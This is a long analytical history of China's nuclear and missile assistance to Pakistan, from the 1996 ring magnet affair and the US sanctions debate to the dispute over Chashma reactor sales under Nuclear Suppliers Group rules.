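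Pakistani officials had assured Washington as late as 1995 that they no longer enriched uranium for weapons. The magnets showed that KRL expected to go on enriching uranium for years in a plant that no inspector could enter. In a speech, *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, Pressler (1996), a Republican senator from South Dakota, took them as proof that the assurances were false. They did not quite prove this, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel.

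### Private protests before 1996

American officials had known of much worse Chinese transfers, including the gift of weapon-grade uranium, but had raised them only in private and sometimes indirectly. When Alexander Haig, President Reagan's first secretary of state, visited Beijing in June 1981, his briefing paper included objections to Chinese sales of uninspected uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa. According to the National Security Archive, its only mention of Pakistan concerned the political damage that a Pakistani nuclear test could cause.

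The US embassy in Beijing believed that trade would give Washington influence. In December 1982 it recommended more nuclear cooperation with China, so that the Chinese would "keep in close touch with us on nuclear issues". The nuclear cooperation agreement of 1985 barred China from using material produced in American-supplied reactors for military purposes, but it contained no wider commitment on proliferation. To address this, Congress imposed the certification requirement that blocked reactor sales until 1997.

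Withholding the reactors hurt China but did not end its contacts with the Pakistani programme. James Woolsey, the CIA director, testified in February 1993 that China had "probably" helped Pakistan with weapons before joining the treaty, and that it was unclear whether the contacts had stopped. The US arms control agency went a little further in its 1995 compliance report, which said China "may have continued to assist" Pakistan's uninspected nuclear programme after China joined.

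At the end of 1992, State Department officials prepared a list of "tools" that the incoming secretary of state, Warren Christopher, could use to bring China up to minimum standards. They ranked the tools by severity, but the government blacked out the details before releasing the paper. The magnet sale became a public test of those tools because, by 1996, Congress had passed a law that prescribed a penalty and a newspaper had reported the sale.

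### The leak and the sanctions law

According to Gertz, the National Security Agency picked up evidence of the deal in December 1995. In January 1996 the State Department quietly asked CNNC about the sale, and CNNC replied that it had "no information". Gertz published the story on 5 February, the day Li Zhaoxing, a Chinese vice foreign minister, was due in Washington. Two days later the Washington Post reported that several officials who knew the intelligence thought its conclusions were beyond doubt.

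Under the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994, a government that "willfully" helped another country work towards nuclear weapons would lose the support of the US Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. The Post put the American business at stake in China at nearly $10 billion. President Clinton could waive the penalty, but on 8 February his press secretary, Mike McCurry, told reporters that Clinton could not do so until the administration had determined the facts, according to a White House news summary (1996). Clinton would therefore have had to find that China had willfully helped Pakistan before he could use the waiver.

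Such a finding would also have affected Pakistan. In 1995 the administration had persuaded Congress to release more than $370 million in American military equipment that Pakistan had bought before sanctions stopped delivery. Pressler argued that the measure would have failed if members had known of the magnets, and some in Congress accused the administration of having known of them at the time.

Boeing and Westinghouse, which was negotiating with CNNC, told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business. Officials considered penalising CNNC alone, or imposing sanctions and then waiving them. At the end of February, Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for China for a month while he looked for more evidence. Einhorn told the Senate a year later that the administration had approved no loans for three months and that the threat had helped to settle the case. Three months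 seems too long, because the bank had approved a guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft to China by mid-April.

### Whether Beijing knew

The law punished only wilful help, so the case for sanctions depended on whether Chinese officials had known about the sale. John Deutch, the CIA director, reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level had probably approved it, and William Perry, the defence secretary, supported him. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the US trade representative's office, which were responsible for promoting trade, answered that there was no solid proof.

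In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), McCurry relayed China's explanation that its enterprises had a fair amount of autonomy and that central authorities might not normally regulate a deal worth only $70,000. He said the United States had no information to contradict this.

The Chinese government's own account of its controls is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In November 1995, a few months after the last shipment, the government published a white paper on arms control. According to this paper, only designated companies could export nuclear goods, and they had to apply for approval "in each instance", with no exemption for small orders. CNNC also answered directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, which Premier Li Peng headed. In 1989 a newsletter published by the Financial Times had already reported that China was helping Iraq to make magnets for centrifuges,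 after British suppliers turned the Iraqis down.

In Beijing in November 1996, a reporter asked Lynn Davis, a State Department under-secretary, how she could defend the finding that China's leaders had not known of the sale when the seller was a state company under the State Council (State Department, *Davis 11/5 Press Conference in Beijing*).

Einhorn gave the most careful defence of the finding in 1997. He said that specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval in China, but that firms often exported dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without asking anyone senior. The administration had concluded only that there was an "insufficient basis" to determine that central authorities knew of the sale in advance or approved it. Einhorn's own description of the magnets as custom-built for KRL weakens this defence, because it makes them look much more like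 specialised equipment than ordinary industrial stock.

The Wisconsin Project, whose director, Gary Milhollin, was a leading critic of the administration's China policy, later wrote that the sale "left no doubt" that it was a knowing contribution to Pakistan's weapons effort. CNEIC surely knew, since it was dealing with one of the best-known nuclear weapons laboratories in the world, but that does not show that the premier did. Deutch thought somebody in the government had approved the order, while China claimed that its top leaders had never heard of it. Both could be true, and on the public evidence that is the most likely explanation. The administration treated the leaders' ignorance as enough to clear the government.

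### The settlement of May 1996

Chinese officials changed their argument several times during the dispute. In February, Li did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". Ten days after the leak, foreign ministry spokesman Shen Guofang said that China had never transferred equipment for producing nuclear weapons to any country, and warned against decisions based on "rumors". When Christopher met Foreign Minister Qian Qichen in The Hague on 19 April, Qian said that China had not violated the treaty and so had no reason to promise anything.

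Both governments had reasons to end the dispute. In March China had fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan, and the United States had sent two aircraft carriers. Washington wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea and was threatening separate trade sanctions over pirated software and films. According to a news account preserved by ibiblio, State Department spokesman Nicholas Burns announced on 10 May that there was "not a sufficient basis" to determine that China had done anything punishable. He said China had given assurances that its government had not known about the sale and that its policy would rule out future sales of such magnets to uninspected plants.

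The next day the Chinese foreign ministry made the one-sentence public pledge that was part of the deal: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." McCurry had told reporters that China would also publicly affirm that its central authorities had been unaware of the transfer. But the statement carried by the official news agency, as Gertz quotes it, did not mention magnets. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese negotiators had rejected repeated American requests for broader public pledges. The promise about magnets therefore rested on private assurances that American officials described. China neither admitted the sale nor accepted any means of enforcing the pledge.

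When a reporter asked what the United States had given in return, McCurry said, "we gave nothing", but Washington had given up the sanctions, and the Export-Import Bank could again support sales to CNNC. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that the Chinese had "proliferated nuclear weapons technology and got away with it". A speaker at the House International Relations Committee hearing *U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* called the decision "shocking" because there was evidence that Chinese officials had organised the sale. In September Congress added "persons" to the sanctions provisions of the Export-Import Bank Act, apparently so that the United States could punish a company without proving what its government knew.

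The 1996 pledge still had value because it closed a gap in Premier Zhao's 1984 toast. The toast had concerned help with nuclear weapons, so a supplier could always say that a part or a piece of advice was for something else. The pledge covered help of any kind to an uninspected plant, whatever the supplier believed about its purpose. Because it applied to plants rather than countries, China could go on building an inspected reactor at Chashma. China also remained free to work with Iran, which had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspection but which Washington suspected of seeking a bomb.

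### Whether the sale broke the treaty

China's legal defence was that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list", the suppliers' list of goods whose export requires safeguards under Article III.2 of the treaty. American officials agreed that the magnets were not listed but argued that the spirit of the treaty forbade anything that would help a non-nuclear state to build a bomb. Pressler told the Senate that an international agreement strictly controlled the magnets, but this contradicted the administration's reading of the list.

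However, the list does not replace the treaty's wording. Article III.2 covers equipment specially made for producing nuclear material, which describes a magnet built for a uranium centrifuge fairly well. China was also relying on the list of the Zangger Committee, which it did not join until October 1997.

Under Article I, China promised not to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make a bomb, and the article has no list of controlled items. But it binds governments. China broke it if CNNC's officials were acting as part of the Chinese state when they filled the order. If they acted only as businessmen, China's fault was failing to control a company it owned, and lawyers can argue about whether that amounts to assistance.

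The Clinton administration avoided the question. In a written answer printed in the U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), it said that a finding about the magnets would be legally distinct from a finding that China had violated the treaty, though the first would "obviously raise questions". It had not concluded that China was in breach. That September, the Congressional Research Service described the sale as "apparently in violation" of both the treaty and US law. On the text alone, the Research Service had the better argument. The American government never made a formal finding, and no international body has ruled on the case.

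### The M-11 missiles

The sanctions Washington imposed on China over missiles give some idea of what penalties might have achieved in the magnet case. China's M-11 ballistic missile can carry a 500-kilogram warhead 300 kilometres, just enough to fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries to restrict the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. China was not a member but promised several times to follow its guidelines.

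In June 1991 the Bush administration penalised two Chinese companies for selling M-11 technology to Pakistan and denied China licences for high-speed computers and satellites. It lifted the penalties the following March, after Qian promised in a letter to observe the guidelines. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, later testified to the Senate that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992.

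The Clinton administration responded in August 1993 with two-year sanctions on eleven Chinese organisations and Pakistan's defence ministry. It based the sanctions on shipments of missile parts, because a finding that China had shipped whole missiles would have required much harsher penalties. American satellites had photographed missile crates at Sargodha air base, but officials reasoned that nobody had seen a missile outside its crate. Hughes, which made satellites for China to launch, lobbied hard against the sanctions, and the administration lifted them after fourteen months in exchange for a new Chinese promise.

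US intelligence agencies said publicly in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The State Department did not make the formal finding until November 2000, and it waived the penalties in the same announcement because China had just made another pledge.

| China's undertaking | What Washington did in return | What US officials or the press reported next |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992: follow the MTCR guidelines | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | 34 M-11s delivered in November 1992 |
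| October 1994: export no ground-to-ground missiles of M-11 class | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | Blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan |
| May 1996: no help to uninspected nuclear plants | No sanctions over the magnets | Furnace and diagnostic equipment, October 1996 |
| October 1997: no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Opened US reactor trade | CNEIC offered Iran a chemical used in making UF6, then withdrew after a US protest |
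| November 2000: no help with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Waived sanctions over the M-11s | Twelve shipments of missile parts to Pakistan in early 2001, and new US sanctions that September |

China made promises whenever Washington had something to offer, and kept some of them only in the narrowest sense. After October 1994 no US agency publicly reported a new delivery of complete missiles to Pakistan. China instead helped Pakistan with a missile factory, which over time may be worth more than a few dozen missiles. The sanctions therefore did not clearly achieve more than the negotiations over the magnets. Staff of the US Senate subcommittee compiled a table of ten press reports of Chinese sales to Iran and Pakistan between 1992 and 1996, and listed only one case, the M-11 parts, in which the US government imposed penalties.

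### The furnace and the certification of 1997

Five months after the pledge, on 9 October 1996, the Washington Times reported on a CIA paper that described another sale by CNEIC to Pakistan, of a "special industrial furnace" and "high-tech diagnostic equipment" for uninspected nuclear plants. High-temperature furnaces can be used to melt uranium or plutonium metal and shape it into bomb cores. The Washington Post reported the next day that the equipment was for the reactor under construction at Khushab.

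The CIA analysts reportedly wrote that the deal "probably" needed senior government approval and that Chinese officials planned to file false papers about the equipment's destination. Chinese technicians were in Pakistan in September, preparing to install the equipment. If this was accurate, China's leaders could not claim ignorance again, and a delivery in September would have broken the pledge even if CNEIC had signed the contract before May.

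Nuclear Monitor's *Chinese proliferation to Pakistan?* (1996) noted that Washington had sent Beijing a protest on 30 August, though it wrongly described the Pakistani plants as open to inspection. The protest may have stopped the sale. Gertz later published intercepted messages showing that China and Pakistan were still making deals months after the pledge, but the National Security Archive notes that it is unclear whether they completed them. The State Department said it did not conclude that China had violated its commitment, but did not say whether or when the goods had moved.

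On the day the furnace story appeared, John Holum, director of the US arms control agency ACDA, told a press conference in Beijing that the May pledge had "considerably alleviated" American concerns and that the Chinese had confirmed it covered ring magnets. But in June 1997 the CIA reported to Congress that China had been Pakistan's main source of nuclear-related equipment and technology in the second half of 1996, immediately after the pledge. That description could include goods for the inspected reactor at Chashma, but Kan reads it as referring to the weapons programme.

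Einhorn argued for engagement in April 1997. He said that China had moved from welcoming the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s to joining the treaty and ending its own nuclear tests, and that its nuclear authorities appeared to have tightened their reviews since May 1996. He counted sanctions as one "complementary tool" among several. He did not claim the same success with missiles or chemicals. That month Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, told Qian that there had been little progress on either, according to the State Department's *Readout on Albright/Qian Meeting* (1997). She also told him that she wanted the 1985 nuclear agreement to take effect.

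The prospect of reactor trade seems to have won more from China than the threat of sanctions had. Premier Li Peng issued China's first nuclear export regulations on 10 September 1997. China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October, and later that month Qian secretly promised in writing to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. On 29 October, with President Jiang Zemin in Washington, Clinton announced that he would certify China's record. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997), officials said that adding conditions would "move the goalpost" and put the gains at risk.

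The classified report behind the certification, of which the government has released only a small part, stated that there was "no direct evidence" of Chinese transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's uninspected programme since the pledge. This wording does not cover advice or visiting technicians, and it leaves open the possibility of indirect evidence. The American nuclear industry had pressed for the certification, and an administration that wanted to open the market had a strong incentive to word the report this way. The National Security Archive's editors still thought that China's conduct was changing, and in 2004 they took its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a sign that it was leaving behind the "narrowly nationalistic approach" of its earlier dealings with Pakistan.

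Einhorn's strongest evidence is that China stopped some sales after Washington complained. In early 1998 American officials learned that CNEIC was using false papers to offer Iran a lifelong supply of hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in making UF6. They protested, and Beijing stopped the sale. The Christian Science Monitor reported a similar outcome that March with Chinese companies trying to sell equipment to Iran and Pakistan. In the 1980s a protest to Beijing had produced only a denial.

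### Chinese firms since 2000

American agencies have never fully cleared China of nuclear assistance to Pakistan. In 1998 the US arms control agency reported "some contacts" between Chinese firms and Pakistan's weapons programme. In 2000 former officials told reporters that they suspected China of equipping a heavy-water plant at Khushab. The Clinton administration denied this but admitted that it did not know where the plant had come from. In November 2003 the CIA told Congress that it could not rule out continuing contacts, despite the 1996 promise. Three months later Vice Admiral Lowell Jacoby, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that Chinese entities "remain involved" with nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, "in some cases" without their government's knowledge. Kan points out that this implies the government did know in other cases.

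By January 2006, the George W. Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese companies fifteen times over missiles and chemicals but had never sanctioned the Chinese government. This followed the approach of May 1996, since officials punished the sellers without having to establish what Beijing knew.

The Wisconsin Project, despite its view of the magnet sale, now accepts that Chinese state companies no longer export equipment for making bomb material without requiring inspection. It says that nominally private firms and middlemen have taken over the trade, and that the authorities neither prevent nor punish it. State companies have not stopped entirely. Wuhan Sanjiang, which belongs to a state missile manufacturer, shipped defence-related items in 2014 to the Pakistani organisation that develops the Shaheen ballistic missiles, and parts suitable for missile launchers in 2017.

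The most recent official findings are similar. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that US government sources indicated the Chinese government had ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but that firms and individuals in China continued to make them. State Department reports of 2024 and 2025 listed Pakistan's programmes among those that Chinese firms and individuals had worked to supply in the previous year. On 28 March 2025 the Commerce Department added a China-based company to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it, for "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities". China promised in 1996 not to assist such activities. American sanctions over Pakistan in 2023 and 2024 concerned its ballistic missiles.

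The statement by US officials in the 2020s that Beijing itself has stopped is good evidence that the Chinese government has largely kept its pledge in its own dealings. The most serious possible exception is the furnace deal of 1996. Those officials had a motive to accuse China, since they were restricting technology sales to it and publicising its misconduct. US officials in 1997 wanted to sell China reactors, which gave them a motive to clear it.

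The pledge referred to "China", however, not just its government, and a private firm's shipment helps an uninspected plant as much as a ministry's does. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that Beijing had never devoted the effort needed to stop such sales, and that after twenty years "it becomes a choice". China now has export laws and a police force able to enforce them, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it was in 1996. By that measure the government has stopped supplying Pakistan's uninspected plants but has not done enough to stop Chinese companies from supplying them.

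## The Chashma reactors and the dispute over Nuclear Suppliers Group rules

The pledge of May 1996 left China free to sell Pakistan power reactors that were open to IAEA inspectors, and it has sold seven. Neither government hid these sales for long, and Pakistani ministers celebrate them at the building sites. The dispute is over whether China was still entitled to make such sales after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in June 2004, and whether the sales help Pakistan's weapons programme.

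CNNC signed the first contract with PAEC in 1991, for a reactor at Chashma. In January 1992 the State Department told its embassy in Beijing to express regret that China had not made full-scope safeguards a condition of the sale, according to cables that the National Security Archive published. China was asking only for item-specific safeguards, and Washington feared that Pakistan would divert some of what it received to its weapons programme. Wu Chengjiang, the Chinese foreign ministry's specialist on proliferation, answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not require full-scope safeguards. He added that China needed the sale and that it would help Pakistan's economy.

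Wu was right about the treaty, and the suppliers did not adopt the full-scope rule until that April. Germany's position in this case was already similar to Washington's. When a Chinese representative asked a German company to quote a price for cooling equipment for the Pakistani reactor, the company declined because its government would not license the export without adequate safeguards. It agreed to quote after he said he wanted the same item for a reactor in China.

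In 1995 the members of the NPT, by then including China, endorsed the principle that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards, but China did not apply it. A year later the NSG's envoy reported that Chinese officials had told him "in no uncertain terms" that they would not make such safeguards a condition of supply. *China’s Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a 2013 paper from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, quotes him and draws on the internal reports of successive NSG chairmen.

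### Seven reactors

| Reactor | Capacity | Deal | First electricity | Standing under NSG rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 325 MW | Contract in 1991 | 2000 | Predates the full-scope rule |
| Chashma 2 | About 325 MW | Agreed in May 2004 | 2011 | Members accepted it as a prior commitment |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | 340 MW each | Announced in April 2005; financing agreed in February 2010 | 2016 and 2017 | Disputed |
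| Karachi 2 and 3 | About 1,100 MW each | Public by 2013 | 2021 and 2022 | Disputed |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 MW | Ground broken in July 2023 | Planned for September 2030 | No exemption for Pakistan |

The six running reactors have a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts (MW). Subtracting the four at Chashma leaves about 1,100 MW for each of the Karachi units, which reports at the time of the sale described as 1,000 MW reactors. Older figures conflict. The American cable of January 1992 put Chashma 1 at 388 MW, and The Washington Times (2010) gave 650 MW each for Chashma 3 and 4, close to the two reactors' combined output.

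### The grandfather clause

The disputed rule is in paragraph 4 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). Paragraph 4(a) sets the full-scope safeguards requirement, which Pakistan does not meet, and paragraph 4(b) allows the exception for safety.

Paragraph 4(c), the grandfather clause, exempts agreements and contracts made on or before 3 April 1992, the day the NSG adopted the rule. For countries that adopted the guidelines later, the rule applies only to agreements made after they did so, which makes China's cut-off June 2004. Under paragraph 4(d), exempt items must still be under IAEA safeguards, and members undertake to work for full-scope safeguards under the old agreements as early as possible.

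The guidelines do not define "agreement". If the word means a deal for a particular reactor, China has to show that it had one for each unit before June 2004. If it also covers a general framework, China need only point to its 1986 agreement with Pakistan on civilian nuclear cooperation, which has no end date and covers the design, construction and operation of power reactors. The wording helps China a little, because the sentence on latecomers uses only "agreements", while the sentence before it has "agreements or contracts". But the broader reading would exempt every reactor China ever sells to Pakistan, its main reactor customer outside the NPT, from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.

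According to the IDSA paper, a Nuclear Suppliers Group working group agreed in 1993 on what the safety exception meant but left "agreements or contracts" undefined. Even the agreed definition failed to resolve the first serious dispute over the exception. In 2000 Russia proposed to send fuel to Tarapur, an Indian power station, and argued that a shortage might cause a radiological hazard. Other members replied that the hazard had to be imminent and that India could avert it without help. The group held a special meeting but reached no decision, and Russia delivered the fuel.

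### What China declared in 2004

Chinese officials saw that Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rules could complicate cooperation with Pakistan well before China joined the group. In 2000 they told the NSG that their export policy already complied with its guidelines, including the principle of full-scope safeguards. In 2001 their negotiator, Ambassador Sha, warned that the safeguards requirement could affect "existing and potential future cooperation" with Pakistan. The next year they asked how members handled existing contracts. The NSG chairman explained the grandfather clause but said that members disagreed about when it applied.

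China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004. Other new members had promised the IAEA that they would follow the group's guidelines before applying, but China wrote that it would follow them once the group had admitted it. The IDSA paper argues that China is therefore very unlikely to have promised, before admission, to give up future reactor sales to Pakistan.

On 18 May 2004, two weeks after China agreed to sell Chashma 2, the House Committee on International Relations questioned the State Department about China's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, closely anticipated the later dispute. He warned against the "Chinese fine print" and said that the United States must not let China justify more reactors years later as "follow on contracts". He wanted a written and exclusive list of what the Pakistani contract covered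 before the group let China in (*Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004).

China apparently did give the group a list, but nobody has published it. The accounts of its contents differ slightly:

- Hibbs (2010), in *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, wrote that China told the members its agreement with Pakistan allowed it to export Chashma 2, small research reactors, and the fuel for them. Mark Hibbs is a specialist on nuclear trade at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington.
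- Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, added, citing people who were present, that China said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors beyond the first two.
- Vishwanathan, in *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2012), gives the fullest version. China would supply fuel and lifetime support for Chashma 1 and 2, heavy water and safety services for the older Karachi reactor, and fuel and safety services for two research reactors.

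None of these versions includes a third or fourth reactor at Chashma. According to Vishwanathan, an Indian academic, US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice publicly repeated the list in April 2006. That was four years before the dispute became public, so Washington did not invent the list to use against China.

The list of permitted exports would have served no purpose if China could add to it at will. When the other members admitted China to the group, they knew about one exception, and the list defined it. China could answer that it only stated its intentions, which can change. Hibbs's second account does describe a declared intention, but his first describes a list of permitted exports.

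### The claim of an earlier agreement

In April 2005, ten months after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), Pakistani officials announced that China would supply two more 300 MW reactors. Little was then heard of the project. In 2011 Sharad Joshi, a researcher at an American centre for non-proliferation studies, described a leaked US cable from 2006 in which a Chinese foreign ministry official called reports of the two reactors baseless and said that China would meet its obligations as an NSG member.

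In March 2010 Hibbs visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing and found the two reactors on a CNNC company's display of its projects up to 2015. CNNC had already announced a financing agreement for them on its website, but removed the statement after outsiders began to ask questions.

The NSG met that June in Christchurch, New Zealand. Ten member governments asked China to explain the sale. *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (Hibbs and Perkovich 2010) describes China's answer as a short statement that all its present and future nuclear trade would comply with its NPT and NSG commitments. China neither confirmed the sale nor claimed an exemption. Hibbs thought this left China free to delay the reactors indefinitely, call them grandfathered, ask for an exemption, or ignore the guidelines.

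In September 2010, China confirmed the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 and attributed it to a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. The German government reported this to its parliament in June 2011 as China's official position. If a 2003 agreement covered the two reactors, paragraph 4(c) of the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines would exempt them on almost any reading.

The claim has three weaknesses. First, China has not published the agreement, and other writers say the trade rests on different ones. Vishwanathan cites the 1991 agreement, and the Indian analyst Patil (2015) cites the 1986 one. Second, an agreement from 2003 should have appeared on the list that China gave NSG members in 2004. Third, according to Vishwanathan, the NSG agreed by consensus in 2006, when China was a member, that anyone using the grandfather clause in future must support the claim with documents such as commercial contracts.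 In mid-2011 China gave a different justification, saying that in 2004 it had told the IAEA about future reactor exports to Pakistan in a confidential declaration, which the other suppliers could not check.

The defence is even weaker for the Karachi reactors. The IDSA paper reports that in 2006 China told Pakistan it could not supply 600 MW units because of intellectual property rights, and offered its own 1,000 MW design instead. China can hardly have agreed before June 2004 to sell a design it first offered in 2006. Only the general agreement of 1986 could cover these reactors or the 1,200 MW unit now under construction at Chashma.

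Chashma 1 and 2 broke no NSG rule. Chashma 3 and 4 probably broke the undertaking that the other members relied on when they admitted China, though China can still defend them from the text of the guidelines. Its defence of the three large reactors depends entirely on the broad reading of "agreement", which would make the full-scope safeguards rule meaningless between China and Pakistan.

### Why the group did nothing

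The Obama administration never accepted China's account. In June 2010 a State Department spokesman said that the new reactors appeared to go beyond what the group had grandfathered and would need an exception by consensus, like the one made for trade with India. In March 2011 Robert Blake, the senior US official for South Asia, called Chashma 3 and 4 "inconsistent" with China's 2004 commitments, though he also stressed Pakistan's need for energy. Dawn reported that European governments also raised the matter at an NSG meeting. India could only object from outside the group because it is not a member. Its officials raised the Karachi sale with China and the NSG in 2013. The foreign secretary called the reactors "a matter of concern", but the deputy national security adviser said that every country was entitled to progress.

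The group could not turn these objections into a ruling. It decides by consensus, so China would have had to agree to a finding against itself. According to the group's account of its own workings, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it takes no collective decisions on export licences. The guidelines provide for consultations if members suspect a violation, but the examples and penalties they mention concern the buyer. Members can agree to cut off a country that explodes a bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. The guidelines set no penalty for a supplier that breaks the rules.

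Several members also preferred not to press China on the matter. Hibbs reported that some regarded a grandfather claim as the least damaging outcome, even if it was not credible, because a formal request for an exemption would have led to a long quarrel over the rules and Chinese pressure on individual governments. If the request had failed, China might have threatened to leave the group. It was becoming one of the largest nuclear exporters, and outside the group it would not have been subject to NSG guidelines. Joshi thought Washington also needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and China's vote for sanctions on Iran.

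The suppliers had some leverage because, as Hibbs pointed out, China needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, and help from French, Japanese, Russian, South Korean and American companies, to go on building reactors at home. No government seems to have been willing to risk that trade over two 340 MW units. Hibbs and Perkovich suggested that members exempt the Chashma reactors if Pakistan declared a halt to nuclear tests and joined negotiations to end the production of bomb material. Pakistan was then blocking those negotiations, but its ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva said in 2011 that it would join them if it received an exemption like India's, so the proposal had some basis. However, China had not asked for an exemption, which left the suppliers with nothing to trade.

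The members again failed to agree at their 2012 meeting in Seattle, and they could not settle the legality of the Karachi sale either when it became public the next year. Henry Sokolski, who directs an American non-proliferation research group, made a fair case against China in 2010, saying that it was not breaking any laws but that a member in good standing had to obey the group's rules.

### The exemption for India

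China and Pakistan answer the criticism mainly by pointing to India. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had no full-scope safeguards either. In September 2008 the NSG, under pressure from the United States, France, Russia and India, allowed its members to supply India's inspected civilian plants. The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* reported that China and some others had misgivings, but they did not block the decision. According to Hibbs, China told the group that it favoured the exemption on the principle of "non-discrimination", which suggests it already had Pakistan in mind.

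In practice, the reactors that France or Russia builds in India and that China builds in Pakistan operate under much the same arrangement. Inspectors monitor the imported plant while a weapons programme continues elsewhere in the country. Pakistan questions why this is acceptable in India but not in Pakistan.

In return for its exemption, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place eight previously uninspected power reactors under safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and support negotiations on a ban on producing bomb material. Pakistan made no such commitments for Chashma, because China made no request to the NSG on its behalf. Pakistan also had little to offer, since its significant uninspected plants were all military.

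American officials also cited A.Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology abroad, which were largely why Washington refused Pakistan an agreement like India's, according to The Express Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*. Vishwanathan says India got its agreement because of its "clean non-proliferation record". India's export record is clean, but it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

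Pakistani officials announced the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 three months before Bush and Singh made their agreement public, so the Indian exemption did not cause the sale, though it did affect its timing and politics. Joshi writes that Pakistan wanted to conclude the deal in 2006, but that China preferred to see whether the US-India agreement would survive. China confirmed the reactors only after the exemption had passed, and Chinese officials then cited the exemption as justification. Washington was in a poor position to complain, since it had pressed China to accept an exception for India.

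Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* reported that China blocked India's application to join the NSG in 2016, despite majority support, arguing that NPT membership was mandatory. The group's own criteria are looser, listing membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty as one of several factors that existing members "should" consider. China therefore treated India's absence from the treaty as decisive for membership while it supplied reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. A Chinese official could reply that joining the group is different from buying from its members, and that a country with uninspected plants should not help write the rules for others. The two positions can be reconciled, but both favour Pakistan.

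Opposition to such trade also extends beyond the dispute between Washington and Beijing. In a 2025 working paper for the NPT's review, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, a bloc of mainly developing countries, called on all treaty members to withhold nuclear technology from states outside the treaty unless they meet the treaty members' conditions. The bloc's governments renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection, and they object to others receiving reactors on easier terms. Their objection applies to India's suppliers as much as to China.

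### Whether inspected reactors help the bomb

Under the rules in IAEA (2026), an item-specific agreement should continue to cover the plutonium that forms in a supplied reactor's fuel and any material the country substitutes for it. Inspectors can follow a fuel assembly from its arrival at Chashma through the reactor to the storage pool, but they have no right to search Pakistan for undeclared plants.

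The Chashma units are pressurised-water reactors, which makes the inspectors' job easier. The operators have to shut them down and open them to change the fuel, and Pakistan's planning minister has said that the country's plants run for up to 18 months between refuellings. An early shutdown would be conspicuous, and inspectors can count the fuel assemblies each time a reactor is opened. Joshi wrongly calls Chashma 3 and 4 heavy-water reactors. That would be a serious matter, because operators can refuel many heavy-water reactors while they run and can take fuel out early, when its plutonium is best for weapons.

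Those inspections cover a large amount of plutonium. A 325 MW reactor running 90 per cent of the time uses about nine tonnes of fuel a year, if it turns a third of its heat into electricity and its fuel gives 35,000 megawatt-days per tonne. The spent fuel is roughly 1 per cent plutonium, so Chashma 1 alone adds some 80 or 90 kilograms of plutonium a year to its storage pool. A Khushab reactor makes about ten kilograms a year, but that plutonium is better suited to weapons and is not under inspection. To get Chashma's plutonium, Pakistan would have to break its safeguards agreement and reprocess the fuel, and there is no published evidence that it has tried.

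According to Joshi, some Indian analysts concluded that the reactors would add little to Pakistan's arsenal, even though they had reason to find a threat. The arsenal's size depends on the enrichment plant at Kahuta, the reactors at Khushab and Pakistan's stock of uranium. The Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go* disagreed, saying that the weapons programme benefits from the civilian reactors. That claim is easier to test by considering fuel, people and money separately.

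Chinese fuel for the Chashma reactors did not free Pakistan's own uranium for bombs, because Pakistan could not have fuelled the reactors itself and would not have had them without the imports. Nine tonnes of fuel enriched to 3 or 4 per cent requires 60 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium, about three times Pakistan's yearly output in the 1980s. It also requires 30,000 to 50,000 separative work units, at least twice what 3,000 centrifuges at Kahuta could have supplied. The argument that imported fuel frees domestic uranium for weapons applies better to India, which had been running power reactors on its own scarce uranium before 2008.

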